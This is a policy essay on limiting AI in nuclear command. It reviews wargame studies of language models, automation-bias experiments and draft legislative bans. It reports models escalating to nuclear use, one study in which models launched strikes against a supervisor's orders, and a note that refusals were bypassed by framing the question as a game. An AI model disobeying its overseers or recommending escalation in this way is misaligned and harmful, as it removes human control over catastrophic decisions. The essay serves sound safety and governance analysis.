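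Such a target is much easier to set than to demonstrate. By a standard statistical rule of thumb, showing with 95% confidence that something happens less than once in 10,000 days takes about 30,000 days, or 82 years, in which it never happens. Showing that two sensors are independent enough to produce only one joint false alarm in 100 million days would take about 300 million days. Simulation can shorten the time, but the result then depends on whether the simulation resembles a war that has never happened. Reactor regulators can work from the failure rates of pumps and valves and from thousands of reactor-years of operation, and they don't usually have to assume that an intelligent opponent is studying the plant for the combination of faults they missed.

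The 1980 chip failure illustrates the problem. An analyst estimating the risk of false alarms in 1979 would have examined satellites, radars and the computers that interpret their data, but the fault was in a test message meant to show that the lines were working. Good risk studies leave some allowance for failures nobody has imagined, but the size of that allowance is a guess. In a calculation about one-in-a-million events, the guess can easily outweigh everything else.

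The test of whether the software is safe enough would also rely mostly on evidence from the military command that wants it, because the systems are secret. That command would be under pressure from a rival believed to be moving faster, and each exception would make the next easier to justify. A fixed rule is cruder, but officials can remember it in a crisis, and another government can understand it without access to the calculations.

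The case for an absolute ban on AI in nuclear command is strongest for the decision to launch, and it doesn't extend to every use. Automating that decision would bring little benefit, because it would save only a few minutes, which matter mainly for silo-based missiles, and submarines already make retaliation nearly certain. The possible loss is close to total, and no person could stop an error before it took effect. Even if automated launch is less risky than it looks, a ban gives up little. In early warning, the benefit could be large and people still judge the result, so a risk test makes more sense, provided that it checks for errors the sensors share instead of scoring each sensor separately. Kimball's position is compatible with this, since he would allow algorithms that assist early warning if they stay physically disconnected from launch authority.

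Decision support is the hardest case. Kimball wants to bar AI-assisted software from selecting targets for nuclear war plans and from revising them once nuclear weapons have been used. A president who has never rehearsed the decision and gets a one-minute briefing may have only unease as a reason to reject the software's ranked list, so the fact that a human still formally chooses may be a weak argument for leniency. An absolute rule is justified if people in that position nearly always take the machine's first suggestion, and much less justified if they often refuse it.

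## What simulated crises show about AI models and the people who rely on them

The harm AI advice could do in a nuclear crisis depends on what the AI recommends and how readily people accept it. Researchers study the recommendations by having language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, play leaders or advisers in simulated crises. They study how readily people accept advice by giving them a task and offering advice that is sometimes wrong. Very few experiments combine the two by giving a person both a nuclear decision and an AI adviser.

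### Payne's tournament

The experiment that attracted the most attention came from King's College London. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) set OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash against one another as leaders of rival nuclear powers. The two invented states, one with far more warheads and the other with a much larger army, loosely resemble the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960.

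In each turn, both models assess the situation, predict the opponent's next move, announce their intentions and then choose an action, which may not match what they announced. They have 30 options, from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. The models see descriptions of the options in words, but not the scores Payne gave them. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

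In 95% of the games, at least one side reached what Payne counts as tactical nuclear use, which begins with a strike on a military target. In 76%, at least one side went as far as threatening the enemy's cities. Full nuclear war broke out three times. Gemini chose it once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme action, but a rule that simulates accidents raised it to the top of the scale. No model picked any of the eight options that conceded something, even when losing badly.

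GPT-5.2's results are the most useful for anyone designing safety tests. In games without a deadline, it crossed the tactical threshold once in six appearances and lost every time it faced another model. With a deadline, it crossed the threshold all eight times and won six. Payne suspects that training had made the model reluctant to escalate but hadn't ruled escalation out. He can't prove this, partly because the games with deadlines also used different scenarios. Still, a tester who had run only the games without deadlines would probably have called GPT-5.2 safe.

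The 95% figure may include threats as well as strikes. Payne counts every choice at or above the first nuclear strike on his scale, but two of the higher options only threaten an attack on cities. He mentions three cases in which a strategic threat came before anyone had used a weapon. King's College London's press release, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), gives 95% as the share of scenarios with threats of nuclear strikes.

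The scoring is a bigger problem. After each turn, the side that had taken the more escalatory action generally gained ground in proportion to the difference, and a five-point lead won the game. The models didn't see the formula, but they saw who was gaining. A player that answered a nuclear strike with a diplomatic protest would soon have lost. Some scenarios also put strong pressure on the models to escalate. In one, the leaders were told that failing to act first "means certain destruction". Still, the rules didn't force escalation. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played one open-ended scenario for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling.

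Payne also invented the accidents, setting their probability at 5% to 15% for each nuclear-level move and allowing them only to make things worse. The LessWrong post *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* takes its title from a headline that someone could accurately write about the three wars, but readers would therefore learn almost nothing about real accidents from it. In War on the Rocks, Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie are more favorable, calling the study thoughtful and more carefully hedged than most headlines about it.

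### Other games, other answers

In 2024, Rivera and colleagues had five earlier models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, run invented nations in a crisis. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the crisis lasted 14 simulated days and that the models could choose from 27 actions, ranging from negotiating to starting a war. All five models escalated at first, in no predictable pattern, and a few runs ended in nuclear strikes.

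Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared models with national-security experts in a simulated US–China crisis and found that the models could be more aggressive and that changes to the scenario affected them considerably. The game had no nuclear options, so it doesn't show whether the experts would have been slower than the models to use nuclear weapons. Fujimoto and Benz summarise a 2025 study by Xu and colleagues, who tested 12 newer models and found that models launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders and that better reasoning did not remove the danger.

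*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, September 2026) is the most direct challenge to Payne. League and Dawson had models play two nuclear-armed states in a border dispute, setting their own aims and describing their own moves. The models avoided war, although they carried out nuclear demonstrations, and they avoided it again after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. When League and Dawson then told that side to resolve the dispute on its own terms, the models launched nuclear weapons. League and Dawson suspect that the game's objectives drive escalation more than anything in the models does. But they ran each version only a few times and departed from Payne's design in at least two ways, so they don't claim to know which change mattered.

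Small changes in the instructions can have a similar effect. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) reduced the crisis to one move. The model advises a nuclear-armed state whose opponent has no nuclear weapons, and launching always wins. Nine models answered 30 times in each of three situations and four languages. When neither side was ahead, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93% of runs in English and 17% in Japanese.

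In another situation, Sonnet launched nuclear weapons in 40% of English runs even though its side was already certain to win. When Touchent added an instruction to write out all its analysis in English, the rate rose to 93%. With the same English prompt and an instruction to reason in Japanese, the rate was 37%. Few officers would expect that asking a model to write out its analysis could more than double how often it launches.

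*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), the largest test, reports less alarming results. It put 151 scenarios to eight American and Chinese models and collected about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, the model acts as an adviser to a real nuclear-armed state and picks from five options: no escalation, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, or using nuclear force. Every model chose nuclear use less than 2% of the time, but chose nuclear threats in between 8% and 22% of answers, depending on the model.

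Jensen and colleagues also asked every question five times. On the escalation questions, all five answers matched in only 43% of cases, and in 24% the same model gave both nuclear and non-nuclear answers. A president's staff might ask the software only once and never learn that its answers vary. The models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States, although some of this difference may reflect the countries' actual doctrines.

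GPT-5.2 took part in three of these experiments, which makes it possible to see how much the design matters.

| Experiment | Decision | How often GPT-5.2 chose nuclear use |
|---|---|---|
| Payne, no deadline | Lead a state for up to 40 turns | 1 of 6 appearances |
| Payne, with a deadline | Lead a state for 12 to 20 turns | 8 of 8 appearances (may include threats) |
| Touchent, in English | Make one move, with no possible retaliation | 100% of runs in all three situations |
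| Jensen and colleagues | Recommend one of five options to a real state | Under 2% of answers |

Part of the difference comes from the number of decisions in each game. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average. If each decision were independent, a model that chose nuclear use in 2% of its decisions would do so at least once in 28% of 16-turn games (1 − 0.98¹⁶). That is enough to explain the results of the open-ended games, but not the result of eight out of eight.

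Panda and Reddie, whom League and Dawson quote, think the cause is the training text, which contains a lot about deterrence and coercion and much less about calming a crisis. GPT-5.2's results support League and Dawson's explanation, since the same model went from almost never launching to always launching. But the models also differ. Given the same English prompt in Touchent's level contest, Claude Opus 4.6 launched in none of its 30 runs and GPT-5.2 launched in all of its runs. Both explanations are probably partly right, and a buyer would have to test the specific model with the instructions it will receive.

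### What carries over to a real crisis

These games are weak as predictions because the models were playing a part. Touchent presented the choice as a board game because several models, particularly Claude Sonnet, refused to answer a direct question about launching a nuclear strike. An officer who asked such a question in a real crisis might get the same refusal, but one who badly wanted an answer could also present the question as a game.

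Payne suggests that the models may lack the fear that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962. But human players in a wargame aren't afraid of dying either, and League and Dawson point out that such games give players a strong bias towards action. A fair comparison would put experts through the same game. Neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues did this, so nobody knows whether threatening nuclear force in 8% to 22% of Jensen's scenarios is reckless or about what generals would do.

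The design of the simulations also limits the results. They start with a crisis or dispute already under way, so their percentages don't estimate how often AI would cause one. Jensen's multiple-choice format leaves out options a real adviser would suggest, such as asking for more information or consulting allies. When Jensen and colleagues added "none of the above" to a sample of the escalation questions, the models chose it 19% of the time. Newer versions have since replaced the three models Payne tested, as he expected.

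Most of these objections don't undermine the finding that a deadline or a change of language can turn a model's restraint into a launch. Real briefings also vary in their wording and often come with deadlines. Even an unrealistic game can show that a model's advice is fragile, but a game would need to be very realistic to show that the advice is sound. *AI Is Not Ready for Strategic Conflicts* (Matlin, 2026) similarly argues that wargames can expose failures but can't establish safety. Matlin opposes using wargames that rely on language models to inform military planning or crisis response without a safety case, which is a documented, auditable argument that the system is safe enough for that use.

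*Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) evaluates an AI-powered opponent in a wargame about a NATO crisis in the Arctic. Officers who practise against such an opponent could come to expect Russia to behave as the AI did, even if no model ever advises them in a war.

### How people treat a machine's advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output over one's own judgment or contrary evidence. Horowitz and Kahn tested for it in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023) with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of the wings and tail whether an aircraft belonged to their own side. Most of them then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right, and whether they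 described its source as extensively tested or still in training.

People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust the algorithm. Those with a little knowledge, a group that probably includes most heads of government, tended to rely on it too much. This effect levelled off among the most knowledgeable.

Soldiers might behave differently, so Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials, while civilians did so in 9.0%. Those rates are low partly because the AI was right in many of the trials. When the AI was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians, after adjusting for differences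 such as age and sex.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, far more often than they accepted wrong advice. That figure seems to include people who had already given the correct answer and had no reason to change it. About half of the cadets' 516 trials would have come with correct advice, and the researchers count 229 rejections, nearly nine in ten of those trials. But cadets had correctly identified 77% of the aircraft during practice, so most of them can't have needed correcting. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that people may keep an answer simply because they are confident in it. Opponents of a ban could argue from the 45% figure that officers are likelier to ignore good software than to obey bad software, but only if it counted just the people who needed correcting.

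The cadets took the source's credentials into account, switching in 8.5% of trials when the researchers said it had been extensively tested and in 4.6% when they said it was still in training. Kahn and colleagues reasonably treat this as good judgment. But the same trust could let a bad recommendation through in a nuclear command post, because no military would install the software without telling the crew that it had passed extensive tests. Kahn and colleagues cite an earlier review which found that people make more errors of this kind with automation that is consistently accurate than with automation whose accuracy varies.

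The study has two more limits that matter for nuclear decisions. It tested cadets rather than generals, and Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now". The researchers also measured automation bias only in the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the picture. A president who hears that 200 missiles are on the way can't check the warning by sight, so the harder rounds, which hid one of the identifying features, are closer to that situation.

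*AI-nuclear integration*, a summary of an undergraduate thesis, describes a survey experiment that comes much closer to the nuclear case. Participants were put in a position like Petrov's in 1983, with an AI system to advise them, and the results showed evidence of automation bias. The experiment would be well worth repeating with serving officers.

### The Patriot shootdowns, an airliner and a Chinese ship

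During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. On 23 March, a Patriot system classified a British Tornado returning to Kuwait as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The Tornado did not answer the battery's identification signal, and the battery's crew fired, killing both airmen. On 2 April, Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 that the system had misidentified as a ballistic missile, killing the pilot. Between the two incidents, an American F-16 pilot whose instruments showed a radar locking on to him fired at what turned out to be a Patriot battery, but nobody was hurt.

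The people supervising the Patriot system had the authority not to fire, but the British inquiry into the Tornado's loss found that Patriot crews had learned to react quickly and trust the system. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) study this problem through three cases: accidents involving Tesla cars, airliner accidents, and Army and Navy air-defence incidents. They think training, design and procedures can reduce it. The comparison with nuclear command is imperfect, because a Patriot crew has far less time than a president and may be the missile's target if it hesitates. But Patriot's software was older, fairly ordinary automation, and the crew would have found it harder to question a trained model whose workings they could not inspect.

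Rejecting correct information from a machine can be worse than trusting it too much. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the information. A general rule of distrusting the machine would not have saved the passengers.

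*AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026) relays a CNN report of a more recent case, in which an analyst at US Special Operations Command used a language model to generate an intelligence report in the spring of 2026. The intelligence report wrongly indicated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme, and the US military quickly prepared to intercept the ship by force. It is uncertain whether an interception would have led to war, but the model brought the two countries closer to a clash without having authority over any weapon.

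### Advice and launch authority

The wargames add little to the case for keeping AI out of the launch decision. A state that automated its retaliation would more likely build something like Lowther and McGiffin's system than use a chatbot to manage a border dispute, and the case against that system would hold even if a model behaved perfectly in every game. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) makes the main argument on the other side, that AI could make nuclear threats more effective. Games between models can't settle this, because it depends on how human opponents respond to the threats.

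Using AI for advice is much closer to what the researchers tested, because a model receives a description of a crisis and returns a recommendation. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* gives the example of US commanders in Europe feeding a model data on Russian troop movements and asking it for ways to deter an attack. They could do that with a commercial model that has no connection to the launch system. Unstable answers and a readiness to recommend nuclear threats would both matter in that situation. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, add that AI could amplify leaders' blind spots and overwhelm them with information in a crisis.

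A rough calculation shows how much protection human approval offers. Suppose a model makes a dangerously bad recommendation one time in ten, and leaders accept one in ten of those, which is close to the cadets' rate. Over 20 consultations, the chance that they accept at least one is 18% (1 − 0.99²⁰). If the recommendations took effect automatically, the chance of at least one bad action would be 88% (1 − 0.9²⁰). Human approval greatly reduces the risk, but 18% is still far too high for decisions about nuclear weapons. The calculation also assumes that each acceptance is independent, but a leader who has trusted the software nineteen times may not examine the twentieth recommendation carefully.

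This evidence doesn't justify banning all AI decision support. In the experiments, people usually refused wrong advice when they could check it, and a total ban would rule out software that might have helped the crew of the Vincennes. The case for a ban is stronger when a model recommends nuclear threats or strikes to someone who has minutes to decide and no independent way to check the advice. In that situation the advice is unstable, and the reassuring results from the cadets don't apply.

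A ban on AI recommendations would still leave a gap if AI were allowed to summarise intelligence. The report about the Chinese ship presented a supposed fact, and the officers who prepared to intercept the ship may not have seen any recommendation they could reject.

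## Writing a nuclear limit: which functions it covers

Anyone drafting a ban on AI in nuclear command has to decide which functions it covers. A ban that covers only the launch order would still let AI write the intelligence summary that persuades a president to give that order, while one that covers everything connected with nuclear weapons would even stop AI from managing spare parts. Since late 2025, American senators, the UN General Assembly and the organisers of an expert conference have all written limits. Their wordings differ enough that some would allow systems the drafters probably wanted to prohibit.

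### From the launch outward

Execution begins once a president has given the order, and in Blair's timeline it takes the missile crews two to seven minutes. AI would help little here, because the crews' job is to follow a checklist quickly. A ban would sacrifice almost no capability, and it would keep people at the last point where someone can notice that an order makes no sense. A ban covering detonation needs more careful drafting, because a warhead's fuze sets it off automatically at a chosen height. If the ban also covered ordinary automation, it would have to exempt fuzes.

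The decision to use nuclear weapons at all comes one step earlier. Banning AI from making it would rule out the automatic mode that Lowther and McGiffin proposed. The disadvantage is again small, since submarines can retaliate later on a person's order.

It is harder to decide whether the limit should cover target selection. Planners can choose fixed targets such as silos and bases years ahead, so AI would matter most for moving targets, such as truck-mounted missile launchers, and for revising the target list after the first strikes. Without AI, a military would hit more empty sites and might ask for more warheads to compensate. It might also miss chances to use a smaller weapon or choose an aim point that kills fewer civilians. A ban would improve stability less than it appears to, because a rival with mobile missiles mainly fears that satellites and AI together will find them, and a ban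 on selecting targets would not restrict that surveillance.

Option planning combines targets, weapons and timing into the choices a president sees. A ban on AI here would remove the unstable recommendations found in the wargames. It would also slow planners down in a regional war, where their peacetime options may not fit and they have only hours to write new ones. Planners have long used computers for the physics involved, such as estimating how fallout will drift. A sensible compromise would let software calculate the consequences of each option but forbid it to rank the options.

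A ban on AI in attack warning could have the greatest downside, because better software might prevent false alarms. A ban on AI in communications could also easily backfire. AI can route messages around damaged links and spot intruders on a network. An enemy will use AI to look for flaws in that network, so its owner should use AI to look for them first. But communications also include software that judges whether a launch order is genuine, and an error there could start a war or prevent a president from stopping one. Within communications, a ban could cover only that task.

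Maintenance is the easiest function to leave out of the limit. There is no obvious way for a model that predicts which missile part will fail next to cause a mistaken launch, and banning it would only make old equipment less reliable.

Weapons research is furthest from the launch and poses a different danger. Since the United States ended explosive testing in 1992, its laboratories have judged ageing warheads largely by computer simulation. A trained model can imitate a slow simulation in a fraction of the time, so scientists can try many more cases. A mistake might lead them to trust a faulty component or replace a sound one, but they would have months to catch it. The greater worry is that if developers train the model on secret design data, a thief who copies it may obtain much of what it learned. Strict security addresses that risk more directly than a ban, although states that want to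 prevent new types of warhead have a separate reason to restrict the research.

### Execution, decision and target selection in three Senate bills

U.S. Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, introduced the *AI Guardrails Act of 2026* in March. It would prohibit the Department of Defense from using AI "for the execution of launching or detonating a nuclear weapon". It would also restrict autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action. The Secretary of Defense could waive that restriction for a year at a time in extraordinary circumstances, if the weapon went against its commander's intentions no more often than trained people do. The nuclear prohibition has no waiver, which makes it a hard limit.

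The Senate Armed Services Committee worded the limit differently in its version of the annual defense bill, *Senate Bill 4784* (2026). Section 1647 would forbid the Secretary to use "autonomy or an artificial intelligence capability" for "the decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", unless another statute provides otherwise.

Each phrase misses a case that the other covers. Suppose a program determines that an attack is under way and sends missile crews an order to fire, and the crews turn their keys. A machine has made the decision, which the committee's wording forbids, but people have carried out the launch, so Slotkin's wording may allow it. Suppose instead that a president approves a response in advance and switches on a system that fires when its sensors indicate an attack. Slotkin's wording forbids this because a machine executes the launch. Under the committee's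 wording, the Pentagon could argue that the president made the decision by switching the system on. This second system is the American "dead hand" that Lowther and McGiffin want, and it is probably the one most supporters of a ban have in mind.

A drafter could close both gaps by forbidding AI to decide on a launch or carry one out, and by requiring a person to make the decision after receiving the report of the attack that the launch would respond to. Without the timing requirement, a president could approve a launch months before the events that are supposed to justify it.

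The committee's wording is better in one respect, because it covers "autonomy" as well as AI and defines autonomy to include any capability that makes an action automatic. That would include an American copy of Russia's rule-based Perimeter system. Slotkin relies on an existing legal definition of AI, under which a machine makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people set. Lawyers could dispute whether a program that just follows a checklist qualifies. But the committee's broader definition could also cover an ordinary fuze, which acts automatically. The word "decision" probably excludes fuzes, but one line exempting them would remove the doubt.

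Three other clauses weaken the committee's ban, or appear to. The first limits section 1647 to lethal autonomous weapons and AI used in lethal targeting, which might not include a system that assessed warnings and issued launch orders. But the same list of prohibitions includes spying on Americans, which has nothing to do with lethal targeting. Applying the scope clause to the list would make that prohibition nearly meaningless, so a court would have good reason to conclude that the clause doesn't limit the nuclear ban.

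The second clause is more troubling. It provides that nothing in the section prevents the "lawful use" of military capabilities, or the rapid deployment of AI, in a crisis or war, which is when nuclear decisions arise. A legal adviser to a frightened government could read the clause as overriding the ban. That reading is probably wrong, because a forbidden use isn't lawful and a specific ban normally outweighs a general clause, but nobody would have time to ask a judge. The same passage describes the section as temporary, until the technology has matured. That may suit drones, but it weakens a rule against machines deciding to start a nuclear war.

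In June, Senator Kirsten Gillibrand of New York introduced the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* in the U.S. Senate. The bill keeps Slotkin's phrase about execution and adds "the selection of targets for the use of a nuclear weapon". It exempts AI that defends military networks and weapons systems from hackers, which avoids the most damaging side effect of a broad ban.

Gillibrand's bill also has a second tier for "high-consequence" AI, which includes any use relating to NC3. Such uses would need realistic testing, a legal review, records of known weaknesses and written approval from an official at least as senior as an under secretary or the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The Pentagon would have to notify Congress 15 days before the first deployment, or within 48 hours afterwards in extraordinary circumstances. The bill comes close to what the evidence on false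 alarms supports, which is a flat ban near the launch and a risk test for warning.

The two tiers overlap. Section 6 forbids AI for nuclear target selection and launch, but section 3 lists the same two uses among those a senior official must approve before deployment. The prohibition should take precedence, but an official who wanted the capability could argue that Congress would not have created an approval procedure for something it had banned. Deleting one line from section 3 would remove the conflict.

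All three bills bind only the Department of Defense. They would not cover a White House adviser who asked a commercial chatbot which strike option to recommend, or the warhead laboratories, which belong to the Department of Energy.

### What happened to the bills

*U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) traces the launch ban to a bipartisan attempt in 2023 by four members of Congress, including Senator Ed Markey and Representative Ted Lieu. In June 2026 Slotkin said she expected her limits to enter the defense bill's base text, the draft that committee leaders agree on before debate. "Base text means there's [bipartisan] agreement," she said, according to NOTUS's *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon’s Use of AI*.

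She was largely right. The committee finished its draft on 10 June, with prohibitions on the same three subjects as hers: nuclear launch, surveillance of Americans and lethal force without human judgment. Liang reports that most of the surrounding text came from a bill that two other Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, had introduced two days earlier. The Republican majority accepted it. The committee also took parts of a bill by Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona to keep human authority over lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*). It left out Gillibrand's ban on AI targeting.

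The parties agreed on the launch decision and little else. In exchange, the text also directs the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI as far as practicable. The House committee's version was much more limited. It required the Pentagon to update its policy within a year and include procedures for identifying which commanders are responsible for authorising and stopping the use of force, according to Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*.

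In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared the bill the House had passed with the Senate committee's version. The House Armed Services Committee released the final version on 8 December (Smith, 2026, *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA*). Negotiators could have changed or dropped the Senate committee's clause before then, so the June wording cannot be assumed to be law.

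### Older American rules and the June memorandum

Congress had already made a weaker statement in Section 1638 of the defense act for fiscal year 2025, which declares it US policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards. The section lists the functioning of the weapons, the validation of orders from command authorities, and the principle that people must take positive action to carry out a president's decision on nuclear use. Including validation was a good choice, since the later bills do not mention it. But a statement of policy does not forbid anything specific, and a crew that turned its keys on a program's instructions would still be taking "positive human actions".

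The Biden administration's October 2024 framework for AI in national security was firmer. It prohibited agencies from removing a human "in the loop" for actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decisions to start or end nuclear use. The word "informing" extends the rule back to warning and advice, further than any of the Senate launch bans. But the rule only requires a human to be present, so a warning model could do nearly all the analysis as long as an officer confirmed the result.

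It is unclear whether this framework still applies. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a new memorandum on AI in national security, NSPM-11. According to Basumallik and colleagues, it orders the Pentagon to change its buying procedures within 120 days so that it can quickly adopt the most advanced models from several companies, and to revise its directive on autonomous weapons within 90 days. Neither they nor Liang says whether the memorandum repealed or kept the 2024 framework. Even if the framework survives, a president can withdraw it without asking Congress, which is a good reason to want a statute.

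### The UN resolution and the Asilomar Principles

The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), known as resolution 80/23, has the widest reach. It demands human "control and oversight" of all nuclear command, control and communications systems, "including those that integrate artificial intelligence", so it also covers older automation such as Perimeter. It urges nuclear-weapon States to publish policies confirming that these systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use. The Assembly adopted the resolution over the opposition of France, the United Kingdom and the United States.

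The resolution is broad, but the Assembly cannot bind states in such matters, and "oversight" is loose enough to describe an officer glancing at a screen. The resolution leaves the meaning of both terms to later discussion. It bans AI only from starting the decision by itself, so it is better understood as a demand for human involvement than as a limit on AI.

The *Asilomar Principles for Governing AI Applications in Nuclear and Biological Security* (Berke, Herzog and colleagues, 2026) came out of a conference in California in April. More than 100 experts from universities, government, civil society and the AI industry took part, but the conference secretariat adopted the text, so the participants may not all have agreed with it. Its second principle is that AI must not "initiate, authorize, or otherwise cause the use of nuclear weapons".

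This closes both gaps in the Senate bills, since it covers both a machine that decides to launch and one that fires the weapon. "Otherwise cause" goes much further. A false warning that leads a president to launch is certainly a cause of that launch, and a mistranslated message may be one too. The phrase would be nearly impossible to apply as a legal rule, because the breach would become clear only after the war had begun. It works better as an instruction to engineers, who can search in advance for ways their software might contribute to a launch.

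Berke and colleagues add three requirements that a regulator could at least partly check. People must be able to review and override AI outputs even under severe time pressure. Civilian and military authorities must be able to audit the data and logic of any AI used in nuclear decision support. New surveillance and nuclear command systems should enter service only when someone has shown that they reduce the risk of nuclear use.

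The audit requirement may be stricter than it looks. Auditors can inspect training data and test a model's outputs, but they cannot yet read the full logic of a large model from its internal numbers. Taken literally, the requirement would exclude most modern language models from advising on nuclear use. The last requirement is stricter still, because it applies to new satellites and radars whether or not they contain AI. Nuclear use is too rare for observation alone to show that a system meets it, so a strict reading would keep old equipment in service for decades, even when it fails more often than its replacement would.

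### Five cases

Applying all seven texts to the same five cases makes their differences clearer. The first case is a model that ranks strike options for a president, and the second is a warning model that reports an attack with 98% confidence. The third is a missile-defence interceptor that has no nuclear warhead and picks its own target under an operator's supervision. The fourth is a nuclear-armed torpedo that a person launches and AI then controls. The fifth is a model that helps design or check warheads. No court has interpreted these texts, so the table is based on their plain wording. It also treats the American rules as if they covered any country's weapons, although they bind only the United States.

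| Text | Ranking strike options | Warning at 98% confidence | Missile-defence interceptor | Nuclear-armed torpedo | Warhead research |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slotkin's bill | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Banned if AI triggers the detonation | Not covered |
| Senate committee's bill | Probably allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Unclear | Not covered |
| Gillibrand's bill | Unclear | Allowed with senior approval | Allowed for local defence | Banned if AI picks the target or triggers the detonation | Not covered |
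| Section 1638 | Allowed | Allowed | Not covered | Probably allowed | Allowed if safeguards stay intact |
| 2024 framework | Allowed with a human in the loop | Allowed with a human in the loop | Not covered | Unclear | Not covered |
| UN resolution 80/23 | Allowed under human control | Allowed under human control | Not covered | Doubtful once out of contact | Not covered |
| Asilomar Principles | Allowed if people can audit and override it | Allowed if shown to reduce risk | Mostly not covered | Probably banned | Allowed with security conditions |

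None of the texts clearly forbids the option-ranking model, even though the wargames give the most cause for concern about this kind of use. The committee's bill comes close by accident, because it bans AI "for the decision", which could mean AI that makes the decision or AI that someone uses while making it. The first reading is more natural, and the second would forbid nearly all decision support. Gillibrand's ban on target selection might apply, because ranking options in effect means ranking sets of targets. But her bill also allows AI to support "prioritization" and "recommendations", so it would need explicit wording to forbid the ranking of nuclear options.

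Every proposal allows the warning model, subject to conditions, and its 98% score shows why conditions are necessary. If the model is well calibrated and its developers trained it on equal numbers of attacks and harmless events, a score of 98% means that its readings are 49 times more likely in an attack than in a harmless event (0.98 ÷ 0.02). On an ordinary day, when the chance of an attack might be 1 in 1,000,000, the alarm would raise that chance to only about 1 in 20,000. In a grave crisis, with a starting chance of 1 in 1,000, the alarm would raise it to about 5%. An officer who sees "98%" will very likely think that missiles are on the way. Only the Asilomar audit requirement seems likely to expose this problem, and only if the auditors think to ask what the percentage means. A drafter could require warning displays to show, alongside any such score, the starting chance it assumes.

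Gillibrand's exception is narrow and may not cover every missile interceptor, even those without nuclear warheads. It applies to supervised systems that defend an occupied installation, ship or aircraft. A national shield such as Golden Dome may not qualify if it chooses its own targets, and the Pentagon would then have to ask Congress for a law naming that system. The committee's bill exempts supervised interceptors from its general rules on human judgment but not from its nuclear ban, so AI could not make the decision to fire a nuclear-armed interceptor.

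The torpedo is the hardest case. The obvious model is Russia's Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo built to carry a nuclear warhead across an ocean, though outsiders don't know how much AI it contains. A person decides to launch it, which may be enough to satisfy the committee's bill. But at 100 kilometres an hour, it would take 80 hours to travel 8,000 kilometres. The war could end in that time, and an order to stop might not reach the torpedo because radio signals barely penetrate the sea. An ICBM can't be recalled either, but it arrives within half an hour of the decision to launch, while the situation is still the same. A good rule for slow weapons would require a second human decision shortly before detonation, which in practice might mean forbidding any nuclear weapon that spends days out of contact.

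Almost none of the texts cover warhead research, mostly because they are about launch. Berke and colleagues come closest to covering it, with a separate principle that nuclear research must become safer, more secure and harder to misuse for spreading weapons. That seems about right, because a laboratory that uses AI to study an ageing component does not bring anyone closer to an accidental war, and a clause forbidding such work would give the nuclear-armed states one more reason to reject the whole ban.

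### What a human would need in order to refuse

Most of these texts depend on a person who could refuse. Meaningful human control requires that this person have the time, information and authority to do so, but the wording of American policy requires less. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service, quoted by Basumallik and colleagues, explains that a person can meet this standard by assessing the situation and deciding to deploy a weapon, which may then operate without manual control.

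This is defensible for a ship's defences against incoming missiles. Applied to nuclear forces, it would permit a dead hand, because a president who switched one on in a crisis would have assessed the situation and decided to deploy it. That is probably the best argument for a separate nuclear clause.

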